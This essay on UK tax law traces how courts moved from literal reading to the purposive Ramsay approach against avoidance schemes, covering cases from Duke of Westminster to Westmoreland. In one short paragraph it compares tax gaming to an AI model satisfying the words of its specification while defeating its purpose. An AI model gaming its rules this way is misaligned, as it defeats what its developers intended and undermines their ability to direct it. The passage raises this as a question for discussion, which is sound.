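# The Ramsay approach: purposive reading of tax statutes as the UK's first defence against tax avoidance

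## Tax avoidance and the literal reading of tax statutes before 1981

Courts in the United Kingdom use the Ramsay approach to decide whether a tax avoidance scheme works. They interpret the tax provision according to its purpose, then apply it to the facts viewed realistically. The approach is named after the House of Lords' 1981 decision in *Ramsay (W T) Ltd v Commissioners of Inland Revenue*. Since 2013, a statutory general anti-abuse rule has provided a further defence against schemes that survive such a reading. Before 1981, judges mostly read tax statutes literally and gave each legal document its own separate effect. Well-advised taxpayers could often use both practices to reduce their tax.

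### Charges, reliefs and ways of paying less

A charge imposes tax and a relief reduces it. In both cases, the statute describes a kind of transaction, and the tax result follows if the facts fit the description. The House of Lords' decision in *Barclays Mercantile Business Finance Ltd v Mawson (Inspector of Taxes)* (2004) opens with a clear example, the allowance for wear and tear on business equipment. Under section 24(1) of the Capital Allowances Act 1990, a trader qualified for the allowance by spending capital on machinery or plant, wholly and exclusively for the trade, and owning it as a result. Disputes therefore tend to be about what the statutory description means or what the taxpayer did.

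Suppose an Act takes £1,000 off an employer's tax bill for each "new employee", and that Parliament passed it to reduce unemployment. One bakery hires ten people because the relief makes them affordable. This is ordinary use of the relief, and the tax motive is harmless because Parliament was counting on it. Another bakery claims for ten people who do not exist, which is evasion. A third engages in avoidance. It dismisses its fifty staff on Friday, takes them back on Monday and claims £50,000, concealing nothing and relying on the words of the Act.

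Evasion is illegal, and it presupposes that the tax is already due. According to the summary in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Snell v R & C Commrs* (2007), the reasoning in a 2006 High Court case was that a taxpayer can evade an actual liability but cannot avoid it. Avoidance is an attempt to stop the liability from arising. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, called the Inland Revenue until 2005, defines avoidance in *Tax gaps* (2025) as operating "within the letter, but not the spirit, of the law". This definition assumes that everyone knows what the letter is. If a court decides that the words, properly read, do catch the transaction, the scheme fails and the taxpayer owes the tax, but has not committed a crime. Older judgments also use the two terms loosely. In the House of Lords' 1984 decision in *Furniss (Inspector of Taxes)*, usually called *Furniss v Dawson*, one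 judge contrasted "acceptable tax avoidance" with "unacceptable tax evasion", although the whole discussion was about avoidance.

Avoidance is now a small part of uncollected tax. HMRC estimated it at £0.7 billion in 2023–24, or 1% of that year's tax gap, the difference between tax due and tax paid. The whole gap was £59.2 billion in 2024–25, according to HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2026), and evasion made up 12% of it, according to PQ Magazine's *The UK tax gap is £59 billion*. These figures come after four decades in which judges and Parliament attacked avoidance schemes, so they are a poor guide to what avoidance cost in the 1970s.

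Avoidance is harder to distinguish from the ordinary use of tax reliefs than from evasion. The tax scholar Judith Freedman, in *Lord Hoffmann, Tax Law and Principles* (2015), cites a count of more than 1,000 reliefs in the UK system and describes how they drift from their original use. For example, a business with no taxable profits cannot benefit from an allowance for machinery, so a bank buys the machine, claims the allowance, and leases the machine to the business on better terms that pass on part of the benefit. That may well be within the policy of the relief. But the bank can take further steps, and Freedman doubts that reasonable people would all agree on which step goes too far.

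### The tribunals and courts

A taxpayer who disputes a tax bill appeals first to a tribunal that hears the evidence and finds the facts. Until 2009 this was either the General Commissioners or the more specialised Special Commissioners. A case could then go to the High Court, the Court of Appeal and finally the House of Lords, where professional judges called the Law Lords sat as the highest court. In 2009 the Supreme Court replaced the Law Lords, the First-tier Tribunal replaced the commissioners, and the Upper Tribunal took over most tax appeals from the High Court. *Timothy Watts v The Commissioners for HMRC*, a recent dispute about losses on government bonds, reached the Court of Appeal through the new tribunals. In Scotland the Court of Session takes the place of the Court of Appeal.

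After the first tribunal's decision, the argument on appeal is about law. Lady Justice Arden explained in the Court of Appeal's *HM Inspector of Taxes v Hitch & Ors* (2001) that a higher court overturns a finding of fact only if no tribunal that acted properly and understood the law could have made it. The meaning of a statute is a question of law, which each court decides afresh, but whether the parties meant what they signed is a question of fact, so the first tribunal's finding usually stands.

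### The Duke of Westminster's gardener

The House of Lords' decision in *Inland Revenue Comrs v Duke of Westminster* (1935) set the terms for tax avoidance before 1981. Lawyers usually date the case 1936, after the volume of law reports that contains it. The Duke paid surtax, an additional income tax on large incomes. In calculating the income subject to surtax, he could not deduct his servants' wages, but he could deduct "annual payments", meaning sums he was legally bound to pay each year, for example under a deed of covenant.

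In August 1930 the Duke signed such a deed in favour of Frank Allman, a gardener who had worked for him for more than 27 years. It bound the Duke to pay Allman 38 shillings a week, or £98 16s a year, for seven years or until one of them died. The money was due whether or not Allman went on working, and the deed left him free to claim full wages for any future work. The Duke's solicitors added in a letter that they expected him, in practice, to be content with the 38 shillings plus whatever would bring the total up to his old wage. Allman signed an acknowledgement and kept working as the Duke's gardener.

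To show the effect, Lord Atkin supposed that Allman earned 60 shillings a week in wages before the deed. Afterwards he would have received 38 shillings under the deed and a further 22 on top. His work and total pay would have stayed the same, but the Duke could now deduct 38 shillings a week for tax. About a hundred of the Duke's employees were said to have similar arrangements.

The commissioners decided that the payments were "in substance" wages, and the High Court agreed. The Court of Appeal found for the Duke, as did the House of Lords, by four votes to one. The majority's main point was that Allman could have stopped working the next morning and still collected his 38 shillings every week. Lord Macmillan thought that the solicitors' letter was a binding agreement, but still found it hard to see how money payable regardless of employment could be a profit from employment. The others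 in the majority read the letter as expressing only a hope about how Allman would behave.

Lord Atkin dissented on a narrow ground. He read the letter as a contract by which Allman accepted the 38 shillings in part payment of his existing wage, and he pointed out that the solicitors had signed it over a contract stamp. He agreed that a court must not go beyond the legal effect of the documents, and that anyone, rich or poor, may arrange their property so as to attract the least tax. The judges were divided over one letter, and none of them supported a general power to tax the economic result.

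Later lawyers took two ideas from the *Duke of Westminster* case. The first is that every man is, in Lord Tomlin's words, "entitled if he can to order his affairs" so as to pay less tax, and that nobody can make him pay more if he succeeds. This idea survived 1981, when Lord Wilberforce repeated it in *Ramsay*. The second is that courts respect the legal form of each document. Lord Tomlin held that the substance of a transaction was the legal rights and duties it created, and that looking for any other "substance" would replace law with the judge's discretion. Lord Russell quoted an 1869 statement of the same attitude, under which whether a person pays tax depends on the letter of the Act, even if the result is harsh or contrary to the Act's spirit.

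### Sham, and the genuine but pointless step

The one exception to respect for legal form was that a court could ignore a sham document. Lord Tomlin mentioned documents that serve only as "a cloak to conceal a different transaction", and noted that nobody had suggested this about the Duke's deeds. Lord Justice Diplock, whom the Court of Appeal quoted in *Hitch*, gave the standard definition in 1967. A sham is an act or document by which the parties mean to give outsiders the appearance of legal rights and obligations different from those they intend to create. All the parties must share that intention.

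In *Hitch*, a family with a farm near Swindon agreed in 1984 to lease it for 999 years to a Singapore company that their tax adviser controlled or managed. In return they were to receive a modest rent and, at some future date, an annuity, which never became payable. Meanwhile the adviser's companies provided houses for one family member's three daughters and put money into a skiing business at his request. The Special Commissioners inferred that the real bargain was an undisclosed one, in which the adviser held the sale money for the family and paid it out on demand. Lady Justice Arden held that the Commissioners were entitled to find that the 1984 agreement was a sham.

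She added that an uncommercial or even artificial agreement is not a sham if the parties mean it to bind them. Most avoidance schemes escaped being shams for this reason. One example, from 1979, came before the House of Lords in *Re McGuckian (No 1)* (1997). A Guernsey company held shares in an Irish textile firm as trustee for Mr and Mrs McGuckian. On 23 November the trustee sold the right to the year's dividend for £396,054 to a company associated with the couple's tax adviser. Four days later the textile firm declared a dividend of £400,055. The money went to a Dublin solicitor acting for the buyer, who passed 99% of it back to the trustee as the price of the sale.

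In commercial terms, a shareholder had received its dividend and paid a 1% fee, but in law it had received the price of an asset, which is ordinarily capital and not income. The commissioner who heard the evidence found no sham. The sale had no purpose apart from tax, but it did transfer the right to the dividend, as the parties intended. The Revenue won only because the House of Lords applied the Ramsay approach eighteen years later.

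A summary of the same judgment, better known as *Commissioners of Inland Revenue v McGuckian*, describes the older attitude as a vice of formalism, in which courts insisted on giving every transaction with its own legal identity its own tax consequences, whatever the terms of the statute. The Duke had used one deed for each servant, so the Lords had no reason to consider longer series of transactions. Once planners realised that a court would consider each transaction separately, they could design a series of genuine steps that cancelled out commercially and left only a tax advantage.

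### Literal and purposive reading

Avoidance schemes also relied on judges' habit of reading statutes literally, giving the words their ordinary meaning and going no further. Under purposive construction, judges read the words in the sense that best serves Parliament's purpose in enacting the provision.

Literal and purposive readings give different results for the third bakery. Read literally, the Act gives it £50,000, because it had no staff on Saturday and fifty people signed new contracts on Monday. A judge who reads purposively would decide that "new employee", in an Act for reducing unemployment, means somebody who adds to the workforce, so the bakery gets nothing. The word "new" can have either meaning, so the judge has not rewritten the Act. The result depends on the provision's purpose, not the taxpayer's motive. If a clerk had dismissed and rehired everyone by mistake, the claim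 would still fail, while the bakery that hired ten extra people purely to get the relief would keep it.

British courts long read statutes literally as a general habit, in tax and elsewhere. Lord Sales (2025), in *The Significance of Purpose in Purposive Construction of Legislation*, traces the rise of this approach to the nineteenth century and gives a late example from 1967. A workman who had fallen while mending a neon installation on a cinema sued his employers under safety regulations that covered the repair or maintenance of a building. The House of Lords unanimously rejected his claim because he had been repairing something on the building, not the building itself. Two years later the law reform bodies for England and Scotland complained that literalism required an "unattainable perfection in draftsmanship". By 1975 Lord Diplock saw a trend towards purposive construction in the previous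 thirty years of House of Lords decisions.

Tax law was slow to follow, though it had never been wholly literal. In *Inland Revenue Commissioners v Luke* (1963), Lord Reid was prepared to do "some violence to the words" where a literal reading would defeat the obvious intention and produce an unreasonable result, but he treated this as a rare necessity. Lord Nicholls later credited *Ramsay* with rescuing tax law from being "some island of literal interpretation", a phrase that Tax Journal's *RBC from the island of literal interpretation to the continental shelf* recalls.

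The old view had a serious argument behind it. A tax takes people's property, only Parliament may impose one, and citizens ought to be able to find their liability in the words of the statute. A judge who looks for a statute's purpose may choose whichever purpose suits the result. Sales takes this objection seriously, in the form the American judge Antonin Scalia gave it, but answers that purposive reading developed because literal reading was frustrating Parliament's aims. That seems right on the bakery's facts, but it is less obvious where a statute has several purposes, or none that anyone can state with confidence, as is often true of tax statutes.

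### Gaming a rule

Gaming a rule means satisfying its words while defeating its purpose. The third bakery does this if the Act is read literally. It is harder to say whether the Duke did, because that depends on the purpose of the deduction for annual payments, which the majority did not consider. Lord Macmillan confined himself to the "technical question" of whether the Duke had come within the language of the rule. The legal scholar Doreen McBarnet calls such gaming "creative compliance", a term Freedman adopts. The taxpayer follows the legislation carefully, but most observers would still think its purpose undermined.

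Developers of AI models also rely on written rules, including a specification, which describes how a model should behave. A model can follow the words of such a rule in a way that its writers never wanted. As in tax law, the question is whether it is enough for the model to interpret its rules by their purpose, or whether it also needs an express rule against gaming them.

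## Ramsay and Furniss v Dawson: treating planned steps as one transaction

W T Ramsay Ltd was a farming company that made a gain of £187,977 when it sold the freehold of its farm. Companies pay corporation tax on such gains after deducting allowable losses, under rules that date from the Finance Act 1965. Ramsay had no loss to deduct, so it bought a ready-made scheme for producing one. The customer only had to say how large a gain it wanted to cancel, and the promoter filled in the figures.

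### How the Ramsay scheme worked

According to the law report of *W.T. Ramsay Ltd v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (1981), Ramsay paid £185,034 for all the shares in a new company, Caithmead Ltd. On 23 February 1973 it also made Caithmead two loans of £218,750 each, at 11% interest, one repayable after 30 years and the other after 31. The loans had two unusual terms. Ramsay could lower the interest on one loan and raise it correspondingly on the other, but only once. If Caithmead repaid a loan early, as it had to if it went into liquidation, it owed the higher of the loan's face value and its market value.

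On 2 March Ramsay cut the interest on the first loan to zero and raised it on the second to 22%. With 31 years of interest at that rate, the second loan was worth far more than £218,750, and a firm of stockbrokers had confirmed that a premium of 80% would be fair. Ramsay sold it the same day for £391,481, a gain of £172,731. The first loan would now have fetched very little on the market, but Caithmead would have to repay it at face value on liquidation.

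The second loan had gained value at the expense of Caithmead, which owed the money. Caithmead had paid £394,663 for another new company, which now bought the second loan and went into liquidation. Caithmead was its only shareholder, so the loan passed to Caithmead and was cancelled. Caithmead had in effect spent £394,663 to cancel a £218,750 debt. On 9 March it went into liquidation too and repaid the first loan in full. Only about £9,000 was left, and Ramsay sold its Caithmead shares for £9,387, a loss of £175,647.

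Ramsay had put £622,534 into Caithmead and received £619,618 from the two loans and the shares, so the two weeks of transactions had cost it £2,916 before interest and fees. A finance company, Slater Walker, lent the money at the start, took security over the assets and got its money back at the end.

Ramsay claimed the loss on the shares and treated the gain on the loan as exempt. Under the 1965 Act, a lender who disposed of an ordinary debt made no chargeable gain unless the debt was a "debt on a security", which roughly means a loan in the nature of an investment. Lord Fraser, a Law Lord who heard the appeal, thought that Parliament had excluded ordinary debts to restrict the losses lenders could claim. Lenders rarely sell a debt at a profit but often lose money on one, and people could otherwise have avoided tax by writing off what their poor relatives owed them. The scheme used this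 restriction on losses to protect a gain. According to Freedman, one of the best ways to create a good scheme is to turn a carefully drafted anti-avoidance rule to a different purpose.

The tax result depended on whether the court looked at each step or at the whole.

| | Each step taken separately | Scheme taken as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the farm | £187,977 | £187,977 |
| Gain of £172,731 on the second loan | exempt | no separate gain |
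| Loss of £175,647 on the Caithmead shares | deducted | no separate loss |
| Taxable gain | £12,330 | £187,977 |

The Revenue could have won on the narrower ground that the second loan was a debt on a security, which made the gain on it taxable. The Special Commissioners accepted this. The High Court disagreed because Caithmead had issued no certificate for the loan, but the Court of Appeal and the House of Lords both sided with the Commissioners. Winning on that ground alone would have left planners free to try again with a loan that looked less like an investment, so in the House of Lords the Revenue argued that the scheme as a whole had no effect for tax. It had held this argument back in the High Court and the Court of Appeal because the majority in an earlier Court of Appeal case, *Floor v Davis*, had insisted on looking at each sale separately.

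### Lord Wilberforce's reasoning

In March 1981 the House of Lords unanimously dismissed Ramsay's appeal. Lord Wilberforce, who gave the leading speech, began with principles that Ramsay's counsel could accept. Only clear words can impose a tax, though a court may consider the context and purpose of an Act to find out what the words mean. A tax motive does not by itself invalidate a transaction, and a transaction that is not a sham is in law what it appears to be.

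He then called the respect for legal form in the *Duke of Westminster* case a cardinal principle, but warned against overextending it. A court must accept a genuine document, but need not look at it "in blinkers, isolated from any context to which it properly belongs". If the parties intended a document to operate as part of a series, the court may treat the series as the transaction. Lord Fraser said that the Duke's case had involved only one transaction, the grant of an annuity, with no larger scheme around it. The distinction is convenient, but the solicitors' letter and the gardener's continued work could also have counted as context.

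Lord Wilberforce treated a series of steps as a composite transaction when the parties intended to carry it through as a whole, even if no contract bound them to do so. Ramsay and the promoter had no such contract, but they expected to complete every step, and there was "no likelihood in practice" that they would not. The commissioners must find the facts, but whether those facts amount to one composite transaction or several independent ones is a question of law.

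After combining the steps, the court still has to apply the words of the Act to the combined transaction. The relevant word in *Ramsay* was "loss". Lord Wilberforce said that Parliament had made the tax for "the real world, not that of make-belief", and that it fell on gains less losses and not on "arithmetical differences". In his view, the legislation did not deal with a loss that appeared at one stage of a single planned operation and was cancelled, as intended, by a later stage. He concluded that Ramsay had made neither a gain nor a loss. Lord Fraser reached the same result by holding that there had been no "disposal" of the shares in the sense the Act required.

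Freedman thinks the appeal to the real world needs "something of a leap". The capital gains legislation was a self-contained code with its own definitions of gain and loss, and it did not refer to the overall economic outcome. In her view, the speeches concentrate much more on the scheme as a whole than on analysing the statute. This criticism is fair, since the judges left much unexplained. But Lord Wilberforce did tie his conclusion to a word in the statute, "loss", which can naturally mean an amount by which somebody is worse off.

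The companion case, *Eilbeck v Rawling*, shows the same reasoning with a different device. Mr Rawling had gains of £355,094 from selling shares. He paid £543,600 for a reversionary interest in a Gibraltar trust, the right to receive the trust fund once another person's right to its income ended. At his request the trustee moved £315,000 of the fund to a Jersey trust in which he held a similar right. He then sold the Gibraltar interest, which now covered a much smaller fund, for £231,130 and claimed a loss of £312,470. He sold the Jersey interest for £312,100 and claimed that his gain on it was exempt.

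Together the two sales brought in £543,230, so Mr Rawling was £370 worse off before fees. Lord Russell pointed out that if Mr Rawling had sold his interest in the remaining fund before the trustee moved the £315,000, nobody could have suggested that the sale made a loss, and reversing the order could not create one. It was also unclear whether any money had existed. The promoter "lent" the price to Mr Rawling, and he directed it to pay the same sum to its own subsidiary. Lord Fraser presumed it had done so by an entry in its books.

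### From circular schemes to a real sale

The House of Lords applied *Ramsay* in December 1981 in *Inland Revenue Commissioners v Burmah Oil Co Ltd*. A subsidiary had issued new shares to its parent, which then disposed of its shareholding and claimed a loss. The payments were circular and left the parent no worse off, so there was again no real loss. The case mattered mainly for Lord Diplock's warning that *Ramsay* marked "a significant change in the approach" to a preordained series of transactions containing steps with no commercial purpose apart from avoiding tax. He said this applied whether or not the series also achieved a legitimate commercial end.

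The scheme in *Furniss v Dawson* did achieve one. George Dawson and his two sons owned most of the shares in two family companies, Fordham and Burton Ltd and Kirkby Garments Ltd. According to the Court of Appeal's *Furniss v Dawson; Murdoch v Dawson* (1983), by September 1971 they had agreed the main details of a sale to an unconnected buyer, Wood Bastow Holdings Ltd, but had not signed a contract. A direct sale would have made them liable to capital gains tax at once. On their solicitors' advice they sold through a new Isle of Man company, Greenjacket Investments Ltd, formed on 16 December.

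On 20 December, the Dawsons exchanged their shares in the family companies for shares in Greenjacket, and Greenjacket immediately sold the family companies to Wood Bastow for £151,500. Greenjacket kept the money as an investment. The Finance Act 1965 gave relief when one company took control of another by issuing its own shares in exchange. The Act treated the exchange as if no disposal had occurred and the new shares as if they were the old ones. The Dawsons would therefore pay no tax until they disposed of their Greenjacket shares. Greenjacket had no gain to tax either, because the shares it had issued for the family companies were also worth £151,500.

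Unlike the scheme in Ramsay, which finished where it started, with its assets exchanged and cancelled within a fortnight, this scheme was not circular. After 20 December, Wood Bastow owned the companies instead of the Dawsons, and Greenjacket held the sale proceeds. The High Court judge called these "enduring legal consequences". The Special Commissioners, the High Court and the Court of Appeal all found for the Dawsons. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Oliver described a "perfectly straightforward and sensible series of transactions" with tax consequences that the Act clearly laid down.

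In *Furniss (Inspector of Taxes) v D.E.R Dawson* (1984), the House of Lords unanimously reversed those decisions. Lord Fraser held that, under *Ramsay*, the tax consequences of a preordained series of steps generally follow from the result of the whole series, whether or not the steps cancel out. The Dawsons had planned the exchange and the sale as one scheme, which as a whole was a sale by them to Wood Bastow for cash. Lord Roskill complained that the lower courts had "looked back to 1936 and not forward from 1982". He hoped the decision would exorcise the ghost of the Duke of Westminster, though he expressed no view on whether the Duke would win if his case came up again.

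Lord Brightman gave the main speech. If the Dawsons, Greenjacket and Wood Bastow had signed a single three-way contract, under which the family transferred the companies to Wood Bastow and Wood Bastow paid Greenjacket, it would have been obvious for tax purposes that the Dawsons had sold their shares and directed the buyer to pay someone else. Lord Brightman saw no reason to treat them differently because they had relied on an informal arrangement. He understood *Ramsay* to give the same tax result when the steps were "pre-ordained rather than pre-contracted".

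He then reduced the principle to two conditions. First, there must be a preordained series of transactions, or one composite transaction, whether or not it achieves a legitimate business end. Second, the series must include steps that have no business purpose apart from avoiding tax. He stressed that such steps can still have a business effect, as the exchange with Greenjacket plainly did. If a case meets both conditions, the court disregards the inserted steps for tax purposes. According to the report of *Furniss (Inspector of Taxes) v Dawson*, it must then look at the end result, and how that result is taxed depends on the terms of the statute.

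With the exchange disregarded, the Dawsons had disposed of their companies to Wood Bastow for £151,500, and any gain was taxable immediately. The exchange still counted for some purposes, since they still owned their Greenjacket shares. One objection was that they would pay tax twice on the same gain, once immediately and again when they sold those shares. Lord Templeman answered four years later in *Craven v White* that the law would treat the Dawsons as having acquired the Greenjacket shares for the price Wood Bastow paid, so only a further rise in value could be taxable later.

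Lord Brightman's test was easier to state than Lord Wilberforce's reasoning, but it gave less weight to the purpose of the provision. Under this test, the scheme would fail for the third bakery in the previous section, which dismisses its staff on Friday and rehires them on Monday. The dismissals are a preordained step with no business purpose, so a court would ignore them and find that the fifty people had been continuously employed, without needing to consider the purpose of the term "new employee".

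Now suppose the Act gives the relief only for recruits who registered as unemployed before they were hired. A bakery finds ten unemployed people who have never registered, tells them to register on Friday, and hires them on Monday. The registrations have no business purpose except securing the relief. A court that applied Lord Brightman's conditions mechanically would disregard the registrations and deny the relief, even though ten unemployed people have found jobs, as Parliament wanted. A court that read the Act purposively might well allow the claim.

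### How certain the next step must be

*Furniss* left advisers unsure how far the courts would go. Lord Scarman said in the case that the law was "in an early stage of development" and that judges had yet to find its limits. According to Hansard (1984), the record of parliamentary proceedings, the Inland Revenue was telling its inspectors in March 1984 that the law was still developing and offering advice from head office on particular cases. One MP asked the government to codify tax practice so that taxpayers could understand it. In a further answer, the minister doubted that comprehensive action was necessary. A year later, another MP asked for a procedure by which taxpayers could get a definitive ruling before they went ahead (Hansard, 1985).

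Family companies often caused difficulty because owners who expected to sell one day could exchange their shares for shares in a holding company before they had a buyer. If they later sold, it was unclear whether the exchange and the sale formed a preordained series. The Lords addressed this problem in July 1988, in three appeals reported together as *Craven (Inspector of Taxes) Appellant and White (Stephen) Respondent* (1988), usually called *Craven v White*.

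The White family owned a company called Queensferry. In 1973 their accountant advised them to merge it with a similar business or sell it, but for three years they managed neither. The extracts from the speeches in Tax Management India (1988) describe what happened next. By May 1976 the Whites had broadly agreed a price with a possible buyer, Oriel, but a meeting on 17 June went badly and they reopened merger talks with another company. On 21 June they arranged to acquire an Isle of Man company, Millor, which could serve as the holding company for a merger and could also save tax if they sold to Oriel. They exchanged their Queensferry shares for Millor shares on 19 July. On 9 August Oriel asked to defer part of the payment and the Whites' side walked out, but the parties agreed later that day and Millor sold Queensferry.

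The transactions were almost the same as the Dawsons', but the Whites were less certain of a sale at the time of the exchange. The Dawsons had settled every important term with Wood Bastow and completed both agreements in one afternoon. On 19 July the Whites did not know whether they would sell to Oriel, merge with the other company or do neither. By three votes to two, the Lords held that the exchange and the sale were separate transactions, and the Whites kept their deferral.

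The three judges in the majority worded the test slightly differently. Lord Keith required the taxpayer, when entering into the first transaction, to be in a position "for all practical purposes" to secure the second. Lord Jauncey, offering only a tentative guide, asked whether negotiations had reached a point where there was no real likelihood that the second transaction would fail to happen, and whether the parties then completed it without genuine interruption. Lord Oliver, who had found for the Dawsons in the Court of Appeal, required agreement on the principal terms and "no practical likelihood" that the transaction would not take place. The summary in *Craven (IOT) v White (Stephen); Inland Revenue Commissioners v Bowater Property Developments* adds that nobody should contemplate the intermediate step as having an independent life in practice.

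Lord Oliver required so much certainty because the court must be able to say there was only one disposal. If the owners do not yet know who will buy their company, or on what terms, a transfer to a holding company cannot already be part of the sale. A later event that was uncertain when a transaction took place does not change the nature of that transaction. He also noted that the exchange with Millor was partly meant to prepare for a merger, which made it doubtful that the Whites' case could meet Lord Brightman's second condition.

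The Revenue had asked for a much wider rule. Its counsel wanted *Furniss* to cover an owner who had a particular sale in mind, such as an auction with unknown bidders, and even one who intended to sell but had chosen neither a method nor a buyer. Lord Jauncey rejected the last of these. The Revenue also lost the *Bowater* appeal, where the two steps were 19 months apart. A property group was negotiating to sell land for £202,500. In March 1980 it split the land among five of its companies, each of which could claim a £50,000 exemption from development land tax. The buyer withdrew in July, returned the following February and bought the land in October 1981 for £260,000.

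Lords Templeman and Goff dissented in the Whites' case. Lord Templeman called the exchange with Millor "a classic *Furniss* scheme". It was meant to avoid tax on an intended sale, which then took place. He thought the result in *Furniss* would have been the same if the Dawsons had still been haggling over the price when they dealt with Greenjacket. Lord Goff read "preordained" as meaning planned in advance, and thought commissioners could use common sense to recognise a composite transaction. He gave the example of a transfer made solely to avoid tax and followed by a planned auction, where the two steps belong to one plan even though the seller cannot know who will bid.

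The dissenters had identified a real weakness in the majority's test, because a well-advised family could avoid the *Furniss* result by setting up its holding company before agreeing terms with a buyer. Lord Jauncey acknowledged this but said it begged the question, because the courts' job was to apply the charging provision, not to act as "the third arm of the revenue". Freedman observes more generally that, as each element of the *Furniss* test acquired its own precedents, planners found the test easier to work around.

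### The objection that judges were legislating

Lord Jauncey's remark reflects a constitutional objection that Ramsay's counsel had made in 1981. They argued that Parliament can close the gap if a scheme escapes a tax, and that only Parliament should lay down a general principle against avoidance. It had done so for some other taxes in section 460 of the Income and Corporation Taxes Act 1970, and Australia and New Zealand also had general provisions. The capital gains legislation had nothing comparable, which suggested that Parliament meant to deal with schemes one at a time, as it had recently done by legislating against "value shifting" (moving value from one asset to another). The Chief Justice of Australia had accepted similar arguments the year before.

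Lord Wilberforce took the objection seriously but denied that the House of Lords was creating a new principle. He said courts had always had to determine the legal nature of a transaction and relate it to existing legislation, and were now doing the same for more sophisticated avoidance schemes. "The courts are not obliged to stand still", he said, while avoidance techniques improve. If they did, either other taxpayers would suffer from the lost revenue or Parliament would be congested with corrective legislation, and most likely both would happen. He also thought the courts could reach a conclusion that matched the parties' own intentions without a new statute.

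The argument about lost revenue shows that a general rule would be useful, but not that judges may make one. The argument from interpretation is more convincing. Parliament had taxed gains less losses, and deciding whether a planned loss with a matching gain was a "loss" was an ordinary task for a judge, although Lord Wilberforce did it rather quickly.

*Furniss* was harder to defend in this way. Parliament had expressly provided that share exchanges did not count as disposals. Under Lord Brightman's conditions, a court could deny that treatment without showing that the exchange fell outside the purpose of the relief. In *Craven v White*, Lord Oliver said that *Furniss* had gone "a considerable step further" than *Ramsay*, because it rearranged real transactions into one that the parties had not carried out. "Judges are not legislators", he said. A court could deny a transaction its statutory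 consequences only if the statute, properly read, did not attach them to that kind of transaction.

Lord Oliver accepted that the transfer to Greenjacket in *Furniss* was not a "disposal" within the meaning of the Act, because it was an inseparable part of a sale to Wood Bastow. But he saw no such basis for ignoring every step that somebody takes to save tax on a later transaction. That would be "to legislate, not to construe", in the words printed by Tax Management India, because it would add a limitation that Parliament had not expressed.

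Other judges were more comfortable with their role. Lord Scarman had written in *Furniss* that unacceptable avoidance was beyond "the blunt instrument of legislation", and that the answer would be found in "judge-made law". Lord Templeman argued in *Craven* that Parliament could not have intended taxpayers to choose to carry out a taxable transaction without paying the tax. His argument has some force, but he assumed that the transaction was taxable, which was the point in dispute. A presumption that applies to every tax statute, whatever its words and purpose, is also hard to distinguish from a general anti-avoidance rule. Lord Goff was more careful. He thought it naive to deny that the *Ramsay* principle was meant to outlaw unacceptable avoidance, but he considered a scheme unacceptable only if it failed on a true construction of the statute.

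According to Freedman, most commentators at the time thought *Ramsay* had introduced a new doctrine, and the courts proceeded on that basis for the next fifteen years. She describes the result as a judicial rule of "doubtful propriety". Peter Millett, the Revenue's counsel in both *Ramsay* and *Furniss*, had drawn on American cases in which courts disregarded transactions that did nothing except reduce tax. Lord Wilberforce quoted two of these as examples, not as authority, and noted that American courts claimed more legislative power than British ones. Lord Hoffmann later remarked that after *Furniss* the "full-blooded American doctrine" appeared to have arrived in the UK. The Lords eventually recast the test as ordinary statutory interpretation, and in *MacNiven v Westmoreland Investments Ltd* (2001) Lord Nicholls denied that Lord Brightman's two conditions had ever been prerequisites.

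## Barclays Mercantile: from a rule about avoidance to ordinary statutory interpretation

After *Furniss*, courts treated Lord Brightman's two conditions as a rule for disregarding preordained steps that had no business purpose. Between 1997 and 2004, the House of Lords replaced this rule with a way of reading statutes according to their purpose, beginning with a case about the McGuckians' dividend.

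### McGuckian and the order of the questions

The McGuckians' Guernsey trustee had sold the right to a dividend for 99% of its value, so that it would receive the money as the price of an asset. The Revenue relied on section 478 of the Income and Corporation Taxes Act 1970, which taxed UK residents who had moved assets abroad but could still enjoy the income those assets produced for somebody overseas. According to the House of Lords judgment, the parties disputed only one of the section's conditions, whether the £396,054 was "income" of the trustee. A majority of the Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland had rejected the Revenue's argument from *Ramsay*.

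The Law Lords accepted it, but for reasons that are hard to reconcile. Lord Browne-Wilkinson thought that the case plainly met Lord Brightman's conditions. He removed the sale and taxed what was left, a dividend paid to a shareholder. In *Commissioners of Inland Revenue v McGuckian* he also called *Ramsay* "an approach to construction", but in his version the court removes the artificial steps before applying the words of the Act. Lord Steyn, whom Freedman quotes, saw *Ramsay* as "an orthodox form of statutory interpretation".

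The order matters because a court that deletes steps before working out what the provision covers may delete one that the provision was meant to cover, as with the bakery that told its unemployed recruits to register before it hired them. If the court interprets the provision first, it may find no reason to ignore any step.

Later in 1997, Lord Hoffmann took the same view as Lord Steyn in *Norglen*, a dispute about an insolvent company's transfer of a legal claim. He said that a tax scheme fails only because the statute, properly interpreted, covers the transaction. He denied that statutes have a "penumbral spirit" that strikes down clever devices, and said the law had no need of "such spooky jurisprudence".

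### Westmoreland and Lord Hoffmann's distinction

The choice between the two versions affected the result in *MacNiven v Westmoreland Investments Ltd* (2001). Westmoreland was a property company that had suffered badly in the property slump of the 1970s. It had borrowed from the trustees of the Electricity Supply Pension Scheme, who also owned its parent. According to Lord Nicholls in the House of Lords, by the late 1980s it was worthless and owed the trustees over £70 million, including more than £40 million of unpaid interest.

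The unpaid interest could still be valuable. Under section 338 of the Income and Corporation Taxes Act 1988, a company could set payments of interest against its profits and carry forward any excess. If Westmoreland paid its arrears, a buyer could move profitable assets into the company and set the accumulated losses against the income. Westmoreland had no money and no prospect of borrowing from an outsider, so the trustees lent it the money in three instalments, and it paid the money straight back to them as interest. Westmoreland owed as much as before but had its deduction, and the pension fund, which Law Gazette's *Revenue* describes as exempt from tax, paid no tax on the interest.

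The Lords found for Westmoreland even though the payments were preordained, circular and made for tax reasons. Section 338 required a payment of interest, and Westmoreland had discharged its debt for interest. An act with that legal effect "would suffice, whatever its commercial purpose may have been" (*MacNiven (Inspector of Taxes) v Westmoreland Investments Ltd*). The result is easier to accept than the circular payments suggest, because Westmoreland had really run up the interest over many years, whereas W T Ramsay Ltd had never suffered the loss it claimed.

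Lord Hoffmann explained the difference between the two cases by distinguishing commercial concepts from juristic (legal) ones. He said the Lords in *Ramsay* had given the words "disposal" and "loss" a commercial meaning. Whether somebody has made a commercial loss depends on the outcome of the whole plan, so a court had to take a view of the facts that "transcended the juristic individuality" of the separate steps. Payment of a debt was a legal concept, and the reason for paying was irrelevant.

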